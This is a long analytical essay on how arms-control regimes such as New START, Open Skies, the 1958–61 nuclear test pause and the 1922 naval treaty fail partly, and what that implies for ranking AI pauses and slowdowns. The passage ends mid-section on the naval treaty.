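# How AI policy regimes fail, and how much failure should count when plans are ranked

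## What it means for a policy regime to fail partly

Most plans to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) are either pauses or slowdowns. A pause stops a defined activity for a time, such as training models above a certain size. A slowdown lets the activity continue at a limited pace. Rivals sometimes leave agreements, cheat on them or let them run out, but people usually argue about these plans by asking what they would achieve if everyone complied. What remains after an agreement fails varies a great deal, as two arms-control treaties show.

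New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and required both to exchange data and admit each other's inspectors, and all of these obligations ended together. By December the two governments had not begun talks on a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

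The Open Skies Treaty, which since 2002 has allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, still operates but has lost a good part of its purpose. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The other 32 members still meet every month in Vienna and review their flight quotas every year, according to *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, an overview by the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the meetings. Germany flew eight missions in 2025, over countries including Norway, Georgia and Canada, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. But no member can now fly over Russia or the United States, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out.

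### Graceful, brittle and fail-deadly designs

A regime is a set of rules, together with the bodies and practices that keep them in force. For the Open Skies treaty, that means the treaty text, the commission in Vienna, the aircraft and their crews, and the members' habit of taking part. A regime has partly collapsed when some of its rules, members or checks have gone while others still work. Open Skies has been in that state since 2020.

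A failure branch is one specific way a plan can break down, followed through to the state of the world it produces. A branch that starts with Russia leaving also has to cover what the other members can still see, whether they stay, and what Russia does once it is free of the regime's limits.

The vocabulary for partial failure comes from engineering. Airliner designers assume that an engine will fail some day, so they give the aircraft enough power to fly without it. Airlines also train crews for the case, so an engine failure normally leads to an early landing, not a crash. Engineers call this graceful degradation, meaning that a system loses function step by step when parts fail instead of all at once. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, in the magazine Asterisk, applies the aircraft example to AI law. Graceful degradation is a more modest aim than full fault tolerance, where users notice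 nothing. In a power cut, a building with a backup generator keeps every light on, while a gracefully degrading one dims the corridors and slows the lifts. Hardly any policy regime could hope to be fully fault tolerant.

A brittle system, by contrast, performs acceptably up to some limit, and then its performance drops steeply. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha sees this weakness in the documents that set out AI companies' tests and limits for their strongest models, because the companies write them assuming that prevention will succeed and say much less about who does what if it fails.

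Fail-deadly design goes further, since a breakdown sets off the harm. Nuclear planners coined the term as a contrast to "fail-safe". British submarine commanders, for example, carry letters with orders to follow if they lose contact with their government, so that destroying the government does not prevent retaliation. A policy regime can be fail-deadly if one party's breach releases all the others from their commitments. Mengesha describes a mild version, in which Anthropic, an AI company, has reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

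There is a real case for clauses that release every party when one breaches. Parties don't want to stay bound after others have left, and the prospect of a general release may keep a wavering member in. But these clauses also let a single breach end restraints that would otherwise have survived it. They can therefore make collapse both less likely and worse, and an argument that mentions only one of these effects is incomplete.

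### Five ways of failing

The simplest failure is expiry, when a rule ends on a date written into it. Everyone gets plenty of notice but may not use it. New START ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, so from early 2021 both sides knew when it would end. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe the central limits for one more year, without verification (checks that each party keeps the rules). President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. The deadline then passed without an agreement, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts, and Trump eventually turned the offer down.

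A party that withdraws openly usually gives the others months of notice. For example, President Putin signed the law taking Russia out of the Open Skies Treaty in June 2021, and the exit took effect on 18 December.

In a secret breach, a party stays in the regime but breaks its rules without notice, perhaps by running a covert project. How much harm this does depends on verification. In its report for 2024, the US State Department judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. The department could not reach a firmer conclusion because inspectors no longer had access and it had to rely on satellites and other remote intelligence.

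A small excess of that kind matters less than a breakout, in which one party moves rapidly past the agreed limit, openly or secretly. The response window is the time the other parties have to act after a breakout begins and before it becomes decisive. The negotiators of New START tried to lengthen it by capping reserve launchers as well as deployed ones, with a combined limit of 800 per side.

A regime that erodes slowly has no clear date of failure. On-site inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* reports that some observers were calling the treaty a "zombie" before it expired. Mengesha describes how erosion can reinforce itself in AI policy. Warning indicators need steady funding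 and skilled staff. When these are lacking, monitoring decays into occasional check-ins that give no warning, which makes further funding look even less worthwhile.

The fifth way is revocation by a successor government, which can use its ordinary powers to cancel what the old one did. No foreign party has to be involved, and no one has to break a promise. The warning can be as short as the time between an election and an inauguration. Asterisk gives the example of President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded in its first week.

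Regimes tend to fail in more than one of these ways. New START eroded, was suspended and then expired in February 2026, a process that took about six years. An analyst who had planned for expiry and expected full inspections until the final day would have been unprepared for the erosion and suspension that came first.

### The ledger of residue

Residue is everything a failed regime leaves behind, compared with a world in which the regime was never tried. Seven entries cover most of it, and each can be a gain or a loss.

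| Entry | As a gain | As a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Time gained | The parties use the delay to prepare | The delay passes unused, or the danger arrives at a worse moment |
| Knowledge | The parties understand each other's forces and how to check them | Old estimates go stale while planners still rely on them |
| Institutions and monitoring equipment | Staff, sensors and meeting places outlive the rule | An empty body uses up money and stands in the way of a better one |
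| Norms and trust | Restraint continues without the law | The breach becomes an argument against the next agreement |
| Overhang (unused capacity that builds up under a restriction) | A reserve deters others from breaking out | Everyone can expand at once |
| Readiness to resume | A party that kept the rules can answer a breach quickly | A cheat has prepared and the others have not |
| Relative power | The more careful party comes out ahead | A cheat or an outsider has caught up |

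The best evidence that institutions can work without their legal core comes from the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996. It has never entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China, have not done so. Yet the CTBTO, the Vienna body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, already runs more than 90 per cent of a planned 337 monitoring facilities (CTBTO, 2026). These have detected every test that North Korea has declared, and their data also help national centres warn of tsunamis. Members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The whole operation costs about $130 million a year. Strictly, the test ban regime never fully started, so it cannot show how well such a network would survive a quarrel among the states that fund it.

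The norm against testing is harder to assess. The CTBTO calls it "firm and virtually unchallenged", and only North Korea has tested in this century. But the CTBTO exists to promote the treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, sounded less sure. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports her warning that any return to testing would erode restraint and could set off tests by others. Both can be right, since restraint that depends on nobody wanting to go first may last for decades and then end within months.

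A regime that partly fails can leave trust lower than it was before the regime began. In 2023 members of the US House Armed Services Committee called the extension of New START naive and argued that agreements nobody can enforce "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". They used one troubled treaty as a reason to doubt all treaties of its kind.

When inspections stop, knowledge fades and the people who hold it leave. Before the pandemic, the United States and Russia made eighteen inspection visits a year under New START. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections, intelligence estimates will have wider ranges and commanders will "probably ask for more stuff". He also said that experienced inspectors are no longer training the next generation, though others could rebuild that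 training.

In April 2024, Germany suspended the treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe, which had limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, but it found an inexpensive way to keep its inspectors in practice. In 2025 it carried out four inspections in partner countries and hosted five, all by bilateral agreement. The visits provided no information about Russia, but the German Federal Foreign Office explains that they were meant to preserve verification skills.

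Overhang, the stock a party holds, differs from readiness, which is how fast the party can use it. New START limited deployed warheads but not the thousands more in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could at most double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles, could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines, and has up to 800 weapons available for bombers. Russia could add roughly 400 on land, 200 to 300 at sea, and hundreds on bombers. If both countries made all these additions, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks this is highly unlikely.

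Crews could load the bombers within days or weeks, but loading the submarines would take many months because each has to return to port. Refilling 50 empty missile silos would take several years. Some of the preparation began before the treaty ended. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work after 1 March 2026 to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START.

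A party that leaves a regime can lose power relative to those that stay. Open Skies members can get the images from every flight, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions* noted at the time that the United States stood to lose that access by withdrawing. For the next year, Russia could still fly over Germany, where a flight in August 2020 had passed over the American air base at Ramstein, but the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Russia lost that advantage when it left too. The Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws* reports that Katarina Kertysova of the European Leadership Network argued that the remaining members should keep the treaty alive because flights over Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina still had value.

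Countries outside a treaty can also gain. China never joined New START, and its arsenal is growing fast. But it would be wrong to attribute all of that growth to the treaty, since China might well have built the same weapons without it.

### Which world to compare with

The judgment in the China case depends on the choice of baseline. A regime's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Conditions on the day before the regime began are easy to look up, but they are a poor baseline because they would have changed even without the regime.

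Suppose that two rivals each own 100 missiles when a cap takes effect, and that without the cap each would have built 20 a year. The cap holds for five years and then collapses. Both rivals have kept their factories ready, so they now build 30 a year, and by the end of year seven each owns 160 missiles. The regime looks like a failure if we compare this with the day before the cap, because both arsenals have grown by 60 per cent. But each rival would have owned 240 missiles without the cap, so the failed regime has still left each with 80 fewer.

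That gain shrinks with time. At 30 missiles a year the two paths meet in year fifteen. If the rivals had stockpiled enough parts to build 60 a year, they would meet halfway through year eight. Catching up should stop there, since by then each side owns what it would have owned anyway. For the failed regime to end up worse than no regime, something else must have changed, for example the number of missiles each side thinks it needs against a rival it now trusts less. (Or one side caught up faster than the other, which can be dangerous well before the totals meet.)

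The day-before baseline can also overstate a regime's success. The CTBTO contrasts more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before 1996 with ten occasions since. But the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the test-ban treaty opened for signature, and the Cold War had ended. Some of the fall would have happened without the treaty. Nobody can observe the world in which a regime was never tried, so analysts have to use earlier trends, governments' written plans and the behaviour of states that stayed out to judge how much difference it made.

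### What AI changes

Judging a policy against conditions on its first day is especially misleading for an AI slowdown. AI systems would keep improving even under a slowdown that held perfectly, so every such plan would count as a failure by that standard.

Explaining the other differences requires a few terms. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. In AI, overhang means the chips, research methods and prepared projects that pile up under a restriction and that developers can use at once when it ends. The comparison with stored warheads understates this problem, because New START's reserve consisted largely of weapons that both countries already had, whereas a pause on training that leaves chip factories running adds to the overhang every month. A slowdown probably leaves a smaller overhang, because developers use some of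 the new capacity as they go. A slowdown is also harder to verify than a pause, because inspectors must measure the pace of development rather than just find out whether a forbidden activity is happening.

An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Researchers disagree about how fast it would be, and its speed matters a great deal for what happens after an agreement fails. A country needs months to reload its submarines with nuclear warheads, and its rival can reload too. If a developer that broke out of an AI agreement could use automated research to turn a small lead into a decisive one, the time to respond might run out before the others agreed on what was happening. Overhang and readiness to resume would then matter far more than they did for nuclear arsenals, and a surviving norm or monthly meeting would matter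 less, unless it helped the others notice sooner.

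## The nuclear test pause of 1958–61

From November 1958 until September 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons. They had signed no agreement, but each had announced that it would stop testing if the others did, and their diplomats met in Geneva to negotiate a permanent ban. The Soviet Union ended the pause with a day or two's notice and then carried out more tests in 65 days than in any earlier full year. Less than two years later the three governments signed a treaty that permanently ended their tests in the atmosphere. Some people therefore remember the pause as preparation for the treaty, while others remember it as a trap for the United States.

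### How the pause began

Fear of fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions, had been growing since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents.

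On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to follow. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so President Eisenhower complained about the timing to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about who would gain from a halt. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year, so a halt would help preserve its lead. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, thought a halt would put the United States at a military disadvantage. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, worried more about losing allies, and asked whether better weapons were worth "moral isolation".

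Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer to work out whether anyone could check compliance with a ban. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors should visit a suspicious site. They also knew little about underground tests. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, later told colleagues that the experts had relied largely on one underground test, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*.

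On 22 August, a day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would open, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, he added that a halt was not disarmament in itself and would be significant if it led to limits on bomb material. Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks but not the halt, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a physicist who helped run American tests from 1945 until his death in 1984. The pause therefore had no common text, and nobody had defined a test, set a period of notice or given anyone the right to inspect.

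All three governments hurried to test while they could. Eisenhower had enlarged that summer's American series in case he decided on a halt, and the laboratories added another, Hardtack II, just before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower complained publicly (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958) but did not resume testing. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the research organisation CNA, suggests that he overlooked the late shots because he hoped the Soviets would stop and because he felt the rush had produced "more testing than thinking".

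### The argument over inspections

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and the smaller the explosion, the more earthquakes resemble it. To check a test ban, inspectors therefore have to visit the sites of some ambiguous tremors. The number of visits they need depends on how often small earthquakes happen in the country and how well instruments can tell them from explosions.

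Hardtack II seemed to make the problem much harder. In January 1959 James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that the network could reliably identify underground explosions only of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. Eisenhower concluded that a treaty would need either far more stations or an exemption for weapons below that size. The Soviet delegation called the new data a diversion and insisted on the experts' report. On 12 February, little more than three months into the pause, Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, told a White House meeting that the Russians would probably not sign an acceptable treaty and that the aim was now to avoid blame for failure.

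American weapons scientists then suggested that a country could hide tests by muffling them. Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would shake the ground far less. In July 1959 Killian's successor, George Kistiakowsky, told Eisenhower that a cavity might weaken the signal 200-fold, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like half a kiloton. To catch explosions that small, inspectors might have to visit about 1,715 Soviet sites a year. But hiding even a ten-kiloton test would require a cavity of roughly a million cubic metres, and John McCloy, a disarmament adviser, doubted that anyone could dig one.

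Part of the American case was wrong. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Soviet scientists objected at the time, and even some in the Air Force had doubts, but the work was so secret that the error went uncorrected for several years. Researchers found it through Project Vela, an American programme on detecting nuclear tests, and by July 1962 the results had led senior officials to reconsider their position.

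The number of inspections a year became the centre of the dispute. Burr and Montford's documents give these positions:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, with each side relying on its own instruments |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 (Kennedy had privately authorised 5) | 2 or 3 |

Vela's correction partly explains why the American position changed. But the Soviet Union never offered more than three inspections a year, and Khrushchev's reasons had little to do with seismology. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A correct count of earthquakes in 1959 would have narrowed the gap and perhaps made the talks less bitter, but it probably would not have produced a treaty. The Senate was also an obstacle, because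 conservative Republicans wanted a system that nobody could evade.

### How the promise weakened

In August 1959 the United States extended its halt to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union replied that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. American support for the halt was already slipping. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for new tests that autumn, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. John McCone, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built and tested American bombs, wanted any extension to run week to week, as Papers Past's *U.S. A-Test Ban* (1959) reported.

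At the end of December, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance, without saying how far in advance. In January 1960 Khrushchev pledged that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western nations did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. From then on the pause depended on these two commitments, and a test by any Western country might end the Soviet one.

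France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and had carried out three more tests by the end of April 1961. The Soviet Union did not resume testing in response, but it cited the French tests when it eventually did so. Leaving out a Western state that was determined to test gave Moscow an excuse.

Eisenhower himself had stretched the terms of the pause. In October 1959 he secretly approved a set of experiments for January 1960, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT. McDonnell thinks they violated at least the spirit of the pause. It is impossible to say whether they broke the pause itself, because the parties had never agreed on how small an explosion still counted as a test.

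The talks came closest to success in the spring of 1960. The Americans proposed to ban everything except underground tests below a seismic magnitude of 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that all sides also refrained from smaller tests, without inspection, for four or five years. Eisenhower agreed to a shorter period. He and Khrushchev were due to settle the remaining questions, including the number of inspections, at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

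John F. Kennedy had promised Eisenhower to respect whatever pause he inherited, and after taking office in January 1961 he offered the Soviet Union fewer inspections and control posts. But his officials increasingly feared secret Soviet tests. In April the intelligence agencies judged these unlikely, because exposure would do so much political damage. But Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, could give no assurance that there were none, and said that catching a small test would be a matter of luck. Robert Komer, on Kennedy's staff, wrote in May that the military case for testing rested less on what the United States would learn than on the growing risk that the Soviets were testing in secret. This argument could be made without evidence of cheating, and it became stronger with every month without inspections.

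The dispute over Berlin finally ended the pause. Khrushchev had threatened since 1958 to cut Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. He renewed the threat when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, and refused to accept more than three inspections. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets seemed responsible. A decision memorandum of 27 July called for preparations to test "not earlier than 1962". By early August Kennedy was telling the National Security Council that the United States should clearly resume testing fairly soon. Both governments were therefore moving to end the pause when East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall on 13 August, and the Soviet Union was ready to test first.

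### The break and the burst

The Soviet government announced at the end of August that it would resume testing. It accused the Western powers of using verification as a pretext for blocking a treaty, according to Bowdoin College's history of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The first explosion followed on 1 September. Two days later Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each side would check with its own instruments. The Soviet Union tested again on the 4th and the 5th. Kennedy ordered underground tests to begin, and he told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times."

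The first American test, on 15 September, yielded 2.6 kilotons. Kennedy had wanted something larger than the first Soviet test, whose yield his officials then put at 100 kilotons. By Ogle's count, the Soviet Union exploded 45 bombs in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (1,000 kilotons). The JFK Library counts 31 over three months. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the most powerful bomb ever tested. Burr and Montford put its yield at 50 megatons and Ogle at 63.

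The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962. Khrushchev had warned in March that American tests would force him to test again, according to Papers Past's *Soviet Threat To Resume Tests*. Kennedy went ahead, and the Soviet Union carried out another large series later in the year. The Americans dropped 24 bombs near Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, and fired others from Johnston Island, using rockets to carry some far above the atmosphere. The last of these shots was on 3 November. Moore's archival study, *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found that the British had agreed to lend Christmas Island with great reluctance and that their generals and atomic scientists had not lobbied hard for tests. The British government's main motive was to support the United States.

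The two superpowers together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union exploded 136 of them in the atmosphere, and its tests in those two years released 77 per cent of the energy from all Soviet tests. Bowdoin attributes the Soviet figures to Kazakhstan, but they must cover the whole Soviet Union, since the biggest bombs went off over the Arctic.

### Prepared and unprepared

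The best contemporary evidence about Soviet preparation is the US State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, a secret intelligence estimate dated 7 September 1961. The analysts thought that Soviet leaders had made the final decision in late July, but that work at the test sites had been under way "for many months" in case they went ahead. The most urgent technical motive was probably to develop missile defences. Soviet leaders also wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin, and they chose a date two days before a conference of neutral states in Belgrade that they expected to condemn any return to testing.

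The estimate does not support the idea that the Soviet Union entered the pause in 1958 planning to break it. The analysts believed that during the spring of 1961 Soviet leaders had expected the Americans to resume testing first and take the blame, which would have given them reason to prepare their own tests. The 1958 undertakings did not forbid preparation, so the Soviet Union could have dozens of weapons ready to fire by September 1961 without cheating.

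The United States, by contrast, had taken apart most of what it needed for testing in Nevada and the Pacific, and on 30 June 1961 it closed down the joint task force that had run its Pacific tests. Ogle describes officials trying to prepare in Nevada without appearing to. General Austin Betts, who directed the Atomic Energy Commission's military work, warned in May that news of the preparations might suggest bad faith at Geneva. In June his colleagues charged work on holes and tunnels to the Vela budget. Journalists toured the Nevada site in July and reported that workers were digging two tunnel complexes for nuclear tests. The Livermore laboratory suggested that the secret was now out and the work could speed up, but Betts's instructions were still to do nothing the press might notice. At the end of August nobody had permission to drill new vertical test holes, and officials were still planning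 to buy cable, which soon became a bottleneck.

Betts lifted the restrictions on 31 August and asked for a first test within two weeks, adding that keeping to the schedule mattered more than collecting data. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that his senior staff thought the procedure "appears insane". The laboratories still met the date, partly because they had kept many of their specialists busy on nuclear rockets and peaceful uses of explosions. Ogle's editors, four colleagues who finished the book after his death, attribute this to luck rather than planning. No comparable work had kept the Pacific teams and equipment together, and the return to testing in the atmosphere took almost eight months.

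### What the pause left behind

The pause delayed testing less than it appears to have. Between 1953 and 1958 the three powers averaged about 38 atmospheric tests a year. At that rate they would have carried out about 160 in the 50 months from November 1958 to the end of 1962. They actually carried out about 175, all in the last 16 months. This calculation is crude, and a higher baseline would be defensible because the rate had climbed steeply by 1958, partly as the powers rushed to test before the pause. But measured against the simple average, the later burst cancelled the whole reduction in the number of tests, and it almost certainly more than cancelled the reduction in explosive power.

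The gain in knowledge outlasted the pause. Vela had separate branches for explosions underground, at high altitude and in space. Once testing resumed, officials gave weapons priority and postponed or absorbed several explosions planned for Vela, but the research continued. It showed that the rock around an explosion affects the strength of the signal, and it produced better instruments. Vela also paid for a worldwide network of about 120 standard seismograph stations, which geologists later used to trace the edges of the earth's tectonic plates. The first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the new treaty took effect. All of this depended on the negotiations, which had shown how little anyone knew about telling bombs from earthquakes, but not on the pause holding.

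Weapons scientists said the pause also led to a loss of knowledge. Robert Thorn, deputy director at Los Alamos, told a congressional panel in 1985 that during the pause his laboratory had certified some weapons without testing them, and that some of these failed when tests resumed. The laboratory had an interest in saying so, because in 1985 it was arguing against a test ban. Still, the claim is specific, and one would expect overconfidence in untested designs after three years without tests.

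Three years of talks also produced draft clauses and taught officials in Washington, London and Moscow exactly where the others would not compromise. In April 1959, when the talks on inspections had stalled, the Americans offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev called this a deception. The idea came up again in September 1961, and in August 1962 the Americans and British presented two full drafts at Geneva, one banning all tests and the other exempting those underground. The Soviet Union rejected both.

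The change in public opinion is harder to credit to the pause. Protest about fallout had begun years earlier, and in 1959, while nobody was testing, Americans learned that earlier explosions had left radioactive deposits in wheat and milk. Yet a Gallup poll in July 1961 found the public two to one in favour of new tests. Americans worried about fallout but also strongly wished not to fall behind the Soviet Union, and after two and a half years without tests the second concern was evidently stronger. It took the burst of tests in 1961–62, and then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, to shift opinion.

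The collapse damaged trust, but not enough to prevent a later agreement. Kennedy said early in 1962 that the United States should never again accept an uninspected moratorium. Seventeen months later his government signed a treaty that required no inspections because it covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

### Did the pause make the 1963 treaty possible?

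The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The negotiators finished in 12 days, which they could hardly have done without the drafts of 1962. Those drafts came out of a dispute over inspections that had gone on since the first winter of the pause.

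The timing suggests, though, that the lack of a text had not been the obstacle. Khrushchev had rejected a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and kept rejecting it until the late spring of 1963. He changed his mind after the Cuban crisis, secret letters between the leaders, and Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, which called for an end to the Cold War and which Khrushchev praised warmly. His quarrel with China probably helped. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing as the country that refused to cooperate.

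The burst of testing that followed the pause may have helped bring about the treaty, as the pause itself did. By 1963 both militaries had two years of fresh results from the kinds of test they were about to give up, and they could go on testing underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had insisted that April on tests in every environment, accepted the treaty only with conditions that included a vigorous underground programme. It seems doubtful that they would have accepted it in 1960, with a backlog of untried designs.

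Negotiations could also have taken place without a pause. The Geneva experts met while the Americans were testing in the Pacific, and the drafts of 1962 appeared in the middle of the burst of testing. The pause gave diplomats political cover to keep talking through the U-2 affair and a change of president. It seems to have made the 1963 treaty quicker to write and easier to imagine, without causing it.

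The treaty was also much narrower than the comprehensive ban that the pause was meant to produce. Underground testing became routine, and the arms competition continued. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. But the three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, so people everywhere breathed in less fallout.

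### Did it give the Soviet Union a lead?

People who think the pause was a mistake have to show that it gave the Soviet Union an advantage. Secret Soviet tests would be the clearest proof, but nobody has shown that there were any. Ogle's history records no test by either side between the last Soviet shot of November 1958 and 1 September 1961, though most of its contributors distrusted test bans and would have been glad to report a violation. The list of Soviet tests that Russia's atomic energy ministry published in 1996 also contains none from that period. The list might omit experiments as tiny as those Eisenhower approved, but these could not have changed the military balance.

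The evidence on the open tests supports the same conclusion. At the end of December 1961, after the large Soviet test series, American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage, but thought the Soviets could overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not resume atmospheric testing. Kennedy made the same point to the public on 2 March 1962, in the speech recorded in Footage Farm's *President Kennedy on Disarmament and Testing* (1962). In July his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, advised him that a complete ban would probably favour the United States, because it was already ahead.

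As a stronger version of the complaint holds, the pause let the Soviet Union store up designs and then test them all at once while the Americans scrambled. American analysts thought the technical case for Soviet tests had grown over time, as one would expect from a halt that left weapons laboratories open. But the United States had also built up an overhang of untested designs, which it used in 1962. The Soviet advantage was a head start of about eight months in atmospheric testing.

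The pause explains only part of the size of the burst of Soviet tests. The bomb of 30 October was far bigger than any military purpose required, and the September estimate had already predicted a very large explosion as a way to apply pressure over Berlin. Without a pause, the Soviet Union would probably have spread its tests over the three years and still staged a spectacular one in the autumn of 1961. The evidence best fits the view that the pause let a backlog of tests build up and the Berlin crisis determined when the Soviet Union carried them out.

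So the case for a Soviet trap is weak, but the critics are right that the United States was lucky the head start was worth so little. According to the September estimate, it was very unlikely that any of the new Soviet development tests could yield usable weapons within a few months. Because it took years to get from a successful test to a deployed missile, eight months of disarray was embarrassing and expensive but not dangerous. In a field where a breakout gave an advantage within weeks, the same disarray might have decided the contest.

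### Readiness as a design question

After this experience, one of the Joint Chiefs' conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty, known as Safeguard C, was that the United States stay ready to resume testing promptly in the environments where the treaty banned it. For several years the Air Force kept aircraft equipped to drop test bombs, sample the clouds and take measurements, and the laboratories took part in realistic exercises. As a return to such testing came to seem unlikely, money and attention went elsewhere. The programme had effectively ended by 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard.

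Kennedy had foreseen the difficulty. Early in 1962 he said he would not simply try another pause with better preparations, because a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place. He said his government had explored the option and found it impossible. Safeguard C partly supports his view, since it lasted about a decade, while the experience of 1962 was fresh. Keeping idle specialists on standby seems to work for a while and then fail without much notice, at about the time people stop worrying.

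Ogle's editors argue for giving people useful work close to the forbidden activity, as the rocket and peaceful-explosion programmes did by accident before 1961. When President Carter sought a complete ban in the late 1970s, his government decided that any treaty should be temporary and should permit very small nuclear experiments, partly to preserve skills. But the more of this work a treaty allows, the better each party can use it to hide preparations for a breakout. For example, the tunnels in the Vela budget could serve either research into detecting cheating or a return to weapons tests.

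Kennedy's other remedy was to inspect preparations as well as tests. This would have addressed the real asymmetry of 1961: the Soviet Union had prepared a huge test series in secret, while American newspapers would report even the digging of a tunnel. But it would also have required far more of the Soviet Union than the few annual inspections it was already refusing.

A fixed notice period would have been a cheaper protection. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had one. Even six months' notice would have covered most of the time the Americans needed to get back to the Pacific, although a longer commitment might have deterred both governments from pausing tests at all. A state willing to break its word can ignore a notice requirement, but the Soviet Union had not even been asked to promise notice before it resumed testing in 1961.

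## The naval limits of 1922–36

Unlike the test pause, the Washington naval treaty had a text, an end date and terms for leaving. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922. They agreed to start almost no new battleships for ten years, to keep each fleet within a fixed size after that, and to give two years' notice before ending the treaty. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France tried to save part of it with a weaker agreement, which lasted until war broke out in 1939.

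### A halt with a planned end

In 1921 the United States and Japan were heading for a naval race. The Americans had been expanding their fleet since 1916, and Japan had responded with plans that included four 47,500-ton ships with 18-inch guns, bigger than any warship afloat. Britain still had the largest navy but could hardly afford to keep its lead. Interest on war debt took 40 per cent of British government spending in the decade to 1929, according to *Planning and Profits* (Miller 2015), a study of the firms that built British warships.

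HMSO's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the official British text, lists what each power could keep and what it gave up. Battleships here include battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour.

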